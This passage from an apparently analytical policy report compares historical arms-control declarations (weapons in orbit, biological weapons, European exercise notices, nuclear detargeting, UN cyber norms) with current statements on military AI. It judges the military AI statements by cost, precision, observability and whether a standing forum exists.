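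Kennedy rejected the advice and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects". On 5 September 1962 his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had no programme to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind* (Buono, 2025) quotes him as saying that doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the idea of a ban without inspections because it would set a precedent and give the Soviet Union time to develop an orbital weapon in secret.

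Moscow first repeated its demand about foreign bases, then dropped it after the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban treaty of August 1963. In September the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the UN General Assembly that his government wanted a ban, and the United States said it had no intention of putting such weapons in space. On 17 October the Assembly adopted resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), which welcomed both statements and called on all states not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

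American officials had discussed the form of the commitment nine days earlier. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk says that a resolution was "nothing more" than a resolution, and that they were starting at the bottom of a "ladder" of obligations and would see how far up they went. William Foster, who ran the arms control agency, thought they might come back to a treaty. The U.S. State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, adds that the American statement would leave room to reopen the question of verification. This is good evidence that officials can deliberately use a non-binding statement as a first step, though according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy also preferred a resolution because it would avoid problems with Congress.

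Rusk also insisted on clear terms. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to leave room for small nuclear weapons in orbit. Rusk replied that if the United States could not answer "yes" when asked whether the ban covered all nuclear weapons, it "had better not go into the arrangement at all". No government has defined as strictly which actions are "critical" to a nuclear decision.

Both superpowers submitted draft treaties in June 1966, and states signed the Outer Space Treaty on 27 January 1967, three years and three months after the resolution. The treaty lets states visit one another's facilities on the Moon but not inspect satellites in orbit, where the ban matters most. The United States relied on its tracking network, which could detect objects in orbit but not what they carried. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had suggested a partial solution at the October meeting recorded by the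 U.S. State Department. He expected few objects in orbit under the arrangement, so if a hundred or more suddenly appeared, that would be a warning sign.

The two governments seem to have kept the promise through the Cold War. The Soviet Union built a missile that could travel partway round the Earth in orbit, but Buono notes that the country never orbited a warhead. He attributes the restraint partly to public feeling about keeping space peaceful and partly to fear of an unpredictable new arms race. Moscow also stopped objecting to spy satellites, a change the United States had badly wanted.

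In 2024 Jake Sullivan accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Vladimir Putin denied. That December the General Assembly reaffirmed the Outer Space Treaty by 167 votes to 4, over Russian objections (Kuramitsu, *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*, 2024). The vote did not establish whether the accusation was true. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) reports that experts who met in Geneva in May 2026 widely considered reopening the treaty unrealistic and preferred to share tracking data and build transparency measures around the existing text. Almost sixty years after Rusk's ladder led to the treaty, it has still not led to verification.

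Like the norm against weapons in orbit, the Lima affirmation renounced something neither government seemed eager to do. But other states can see the rocket launch needed to put a weapon in orbit, whereas a state can connect a program to a nuclear launch system indoors and would need to do so only once.

### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* gives the American programme's budget at the time as $300 million a year, so Nixon was giving up a substantial programme. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes the decision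 to international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors.

Nixon's declaration probably sped up a treaty that diplomats were already discussing. States opened the Biological Weapons Convention for signature in April 1972, less than two and a half years after his announcement. This looks like the fastest move from declaration to treaty in any of the five cases, but Britain had proposed a separate convention on biological weapons in 1968, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war. Historians at the U.S. State Department write that Nixon's announcement was supposed to lead to Senate ratification of both agreements, which did not happen during his first term.

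The convention had no inspections. Nixon had promised in 1969 that American intelligence would "watch carefully the nature and extent of the biological programs of others" (text reproduced in Dilemma X's 2013 blog post, *Remembering yesteryear*). This did not stop the Soviet Union from joining the convention and secretly continuing a weapons programme until at least 1992. Satellite photographs were of limited help because vaccine and weapons laboratories can use much the same equipment.

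Governments later negotiated a protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed in 2001 when the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote him as saying that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". Some governments could say the same of military software, which is also small, easy to hide and similar to civilian products.

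Nixon judged that the United States could do without these weapons, and Soviet leaders evidently valued them more. One side may therefore give up much less than the other by accepting the same restraint, and a declaration does not show this. The case is an imperfect warning about Lima, though, because the secret programme gave the Soviet Union an extra weapon. A state that secretly removed people from its launch decisions would gain mainly speed, and would increase its own risk of starting a war by mistake.

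### Military exercises in Europe

In August 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political agreement that was not legally binding. They agreed, among other things, to notify one another of large military exercises, because an exercise could hide the start of a real invasion. The U.S. State Department's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) contains the history of these notices and the much stricter rules that replaced them.

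| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Size that required notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Host must invite them at 17,000 troops |
| Prohibited exercises | None | More than 40,000 troops without listing in the previous year's calendar; more than 75,000 without about two years' notice |
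| On-site inspection | None | Up to three a year in each state, with no right of refusal |

The move from the first column to the second took eleven years. The Final Act had provided for regular follow-up meetings, and at one of them, held in Madrid from 1980 to 1983, the states agreed to negotiate new measures that would be militarily significant and verifiable. The talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984. For the first eighteen months, delegates mostly argued about whether to adopt the broad declarations that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted or the concrete measures that NATO had proposed. A meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in late 1985 helped, but agreement became likely only when the Soviet Union indicated in the late summer of 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection.

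Under the inspection rules, a state that doubted another's compliance could ask to inspect a specific area. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors into the country within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area, on the ground or from the air. A dispute about the reasons for the request could not delay the inspection. The host could close sensitive sites, but it had to keep the closed areas small and could not use them to hide a military exercise.

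Lundin, in a paper for the Toda Peace Institute, writes that military establishments in several countries, not only in Moscow, strongly resisted these inspections. Because so few were allowed, he thinks they mattered mainly for the principle and the confidence they created. They were also unusually safe for the host. Four people can count tanks in a field without learning how the tanks' radios work, so the inspections avoided most of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

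The Stockholm Document describes its measures as "politically binding" and was not a treaty, but it banned certain exercises and let foreigners check compliance. It was precise enough to count as a formal limit. In Stockholm, governments agreed on verification without settling the question of legal force, which both campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons and governments that oppose one tend to treat as the main issue.

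Separate talks between NATO and the Warsaw Pact began in Vienna in March 1989 and led to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and it provided for inspections. In the same month, the wider group of states adopted the Vienna Document 1990, which added to the Stockholm rules, according to a yearbook edited by IFSH (1997). Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended theirs.

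Gorbachev's change in Soviet policy may explain more of this success than the Helsinki notices do. Patient diplomacy had not been enough in the talks on cutting forces in central Europe, which had run since 1973 without result. The notices may have helped because, when Soviet policy changed, negotiators already had a text to improve, numbers to argue about and a conference to meet in. But the 1990 treaty capped equipment rather than exercises, so it was hardly a stronger version of the same norm. An exercise of 13,000 troops is also harder to hide than a change in a targeting program.

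### Nuclear detargeting

The closest precedent for Lima is Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin's announcement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. They said they would order the "detargeting" of their strategic nuclear missiles by 30 May, according to the text in FAS's *Mutual Detargeting*. Detargeting means setting a missile's computer so that the missile is not routinely aimed at the other country.

This promise was firmer than the one in Lima because it named an act and a date. American forces carried it out. FAS reports that some American missiles then held no targeting information, while older ones were aimed at the ocean, and that crews could restore the targets within seconds or minutes. Nobody outside Russia could confirm what Russian forces had done, because the presidents had not arranged any verification.

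In *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting*, Blair (1997) told a congressional subcommittee that the Russian measures were purely symbolic. According to his research, Russian missiles were on a "zero flight plan" but kept their wartime targets in memory. The general staff could re-aim all the missiles in silos within ten seconds by sending one order over a computer network. A Russian missile launched by accident would automatically return to its wartime target, whereas an American one would fall into the ocean. *Strategic Detargeting*, an article in The Moscow Times, argued that the agreement still made accidental nuclear war less likely, but if Blair was right, that was true only of accidents with American missiles.

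The United States and China announced a similar arrangement on 27 June 1998. FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* quotes a Pentagon briefer who said ten days later that no details "had been worked out" and that American forces had not been aimed at any country since 1994. The United States had therefore promised China something it was already doing, and it probably did so again in Lima.

Both commitments concern something hidden inside a nuclear command system, and neither came with a way to check it. A Russian general in 1995 would have been foolish to plan on American missiles staying untargeted, and a Chinese general today has little more reason to rely on the Lima pledge. Neither commitment gives the other side more warning time or a reason to keep fewer weapons on alert.

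The Lima affirmation could still prove harder to break quickly. Re-aiming a missile takes seconds, but a state that wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war would have to design the system, test it and train people to maintain it. That could take years, and intelligence agencies might notice. The advantage disappears if the state already has such a system and keeps it switched off. Blair described one in Russia, called Perimeter, which the general staff could activate to make retaliation almost automatic if an attack killed the country's leaders. Russia is not a party to the affirmation, but Perimeter shows that a state can set up automation long before a crisis and turn it on quickly.

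Detargeting never became a limit, although the American practice continued. The Obama administration's Nuclear Posture Review endorsed it, according to NTI's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*. In January 2022 all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia and China, said they did not target their weapons at one another or at any other state. The Soviet Union had also pledged in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, but Blair told the subcommittee that Russia abandoned this pledge in its 1993 military doctrine. Russia's conventional army had collapsed, so the pledge had become harder to keep.

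### The UN norms on cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one of them, states should not damage other countries' critical infrastructure through operations that violate their international obligations. Eleven years later, the norms are still voluntary and nobody verifies compliance. Europe took about as long to move from the voluntary notice of military exercises agreed at Helsinki in 1975 to the mandatory notice and inspections agreed at Stockholm in 1986.

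Diplomats have made progress on where to discuss the subject. Temporary groups had discussed it since 2004, and in July 2025 states agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed it but observed that technology and great-power rivalry had outpaced the effort to devise norms. The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. Two working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December, and a conference will review the arrangements every five years.

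Governments still disagree about what the norms are for. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), the Pacific Islands Forum told the July session that the priority must be to carry out the eleven norms fully, and that many small states were still building the capacity to do so. Russia wanted legally binding agreements, the Russian association NAMIB reported in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that states have moved this disagreement into a permanent venue without resolving it, and that the consensus rule gives each state a veto. States also blocked 50 of the first 92 organisations that asked to take part, many of which run or study the networks in question.

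Conduct has not improved in any obvious way. Romania told the session that a week earlier it had joined other European states in condemning hostile cyber activity by groups under Russian control. The Red Cross reported that cyber operations in current wars do not spare medical facilities. Russia supports binding rules while facing such accusations, which shows that a state may call for a treaty and still be a doubtful partner in one. The norms do give victims an agreed standard to cite when they complain. The European Union has published an overview of the laws and institutions it uses to implement the norms, which is more than most endorsers of the Political Declaration appear to have done.

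Comparison with the cyber norms may make the Political Declaration's prospects look worse than they are. Governments use cyber operations against one another every day and hide them, so the cyber norms are meant to restrain something states are eager to do. Most of the Declaration's measures are in a ministry's own interest, so it could succeed as good practice where the cyber norms have struggled, but that would not bring it any closer to being a limit.

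### Conditions that recur

| Case | First statement | What followed | Time taken | Verification | Main causes of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in orbit | US statement of 1962; US and Soviet statements and resolution 1884, 1963 | Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 3 years 3 months from the resolution | National tracking only | Low military value; Soviet acceptance of spy satellites; Kennedy's intervention |
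| Biological weapons | US renunciation, 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Under 2 years 6 months | None; talks failed in 2001 | Low value to the US; an existing British proposal |
| European exercises | Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986; conventional forces treaty, 1990 | 11 years; 15 years | On-site inspection | Countable forces; regular meetings; change in Soviet policy |
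| Detargeting | US–Russian statement, 1994; US–Chinese, 1998 | No formal limit | 32 and 28 years so far | None | Easy to promise, impossible to see, quick to reverse |
| Cyber norms | UN experts' report, 2015 | Permanent forum, 2026 | 11 years so far | None | Covert activity; dispute over binding rules |

The three successes among these five cases are not a reliable guide to how often declared norms succeed. The cases are well known, and people remember declarations that led to treaties better than those that led nowhere. The cases are also not independent, since most involve Washington and Moscow and several depended on the same thaws in the Cold War. Even with five independent cases chosen at random, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The cases are more useful for showing how a norm can grow or stall.

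Governments found several of these promises easier to make because they gave up little military advantage, and in space this also helped them accept a treaty. It did much less to bring about verification. A government that sees little use for a weapon may decide that inspectors aren't worth the trouble, as Kennedy did in 1962. The military advantage a government gives up by keeping a promise can also change, as Russia's retreat from its no-first-use pledge shows.

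All three cases that produced limits had precise terms. Even the voluntary Helsinki notices specified a number of troops and a number of days, so negotiators in Stockholm could discuss lowering the troop threshold from 25,000 to 13,000. "Appropriate care" is harder to tighten in this way. Detargeting was also precise, but this helped little because nobody could look inside the missiles to check.

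Whether conduct could be observed best explains which norms came to be verified. Military exercises take place outdoors, and tanks are easy to count. Observers could see a satellite but not its cargo, and they could see very little of a laboratory, a missile's computer memory or a cyber operation. States still agreed to ban weapons in orbit and biological weapons, so a norm can become law even when compliance can't be verified.

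A standing forum kept European states discussing the subject through some very bad years, including the early 1980s. The cyber talks have had various forums for two decades without producing a limit, so meetings alone are not enough. Reaching limits also took political leaders willing to overrule cautious officials. Kennedy did this in 1962, and the Stockholm inspections went ahead despite military resistance in several countries.

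### The military AI statements by the same measures

| Statement | Low military cost? | Precise terms? | Observable conduct? | Standing forum? | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Mostly | No | Published information only | Meetings of endorsing states, with little public trace since 2024 | Cyber norms |
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | Yes | No | Public statements only | Summits, with none announced for 2027 | Cyber norms |
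| REAIM Blueprint, Seoul | Mostly | In part, on nuclear weapons | Hardly | As above | Cyber norms; detargeting for the nuclear clause |
| A Coruña document | Some cost in records and reporting | In part | Audit trails and visits, if the host allows them | As above | Helsinki, without the superpowers |
| Lima affirmation | Yes | Yes, for one act | No | None | Detargeting |
| Shenzhen understanding | Depends on which version is right | No agreed text | No | Leaders' meetings and an AI safety channel | Detargeting in 1998 |

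The A Coruña document comes nearest to the one precedent that ended in inspections, the 1975 Helsinki agreement. Its voluntary visits resemble the Helsinki provision that let states invite observers to military exercises. But the Helsinki signatories included both superpowers and agreed on numerical thresholds, whereas the A Coruña document has no thresholds and none of the United States, China and Russia joined it. The Lima affirmation includes two of the most important powers, the United States and China, and covers a specific subject, but neither country could observe whether the other was complying. Combining the strengths of the two texts would require the United States and China to accept procedures they have so far avoided.

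The Political Declaration's age does not yet settle whether it will lead to something stronger. It is older than resolution 1884 was when states signed the Outer Space Treaty, so supporters can no longer cite that case as a reason to expect a treaty soon. They can still point out that after the Helsinki notices were adopted, governments took eight years to agree to negotiate something stronger. That comparison holds only if the endorsing states keep meeting, as the Helsinki states did.

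A text modelled on Helsinki would start with something that can be counted. For example, governments could promise 21 days' notice of any exercise with more than 500 armed drones, and later lower that threshold or admit observers. Satellites and visitors could help to check the number of drones, but not how many of them chose their own targets, so the rule would limit surprise rather than autonomy. It would also require armed forces to give up some secrecy about how they mean to use their drones, a requirement the present statements have mostly avoided.
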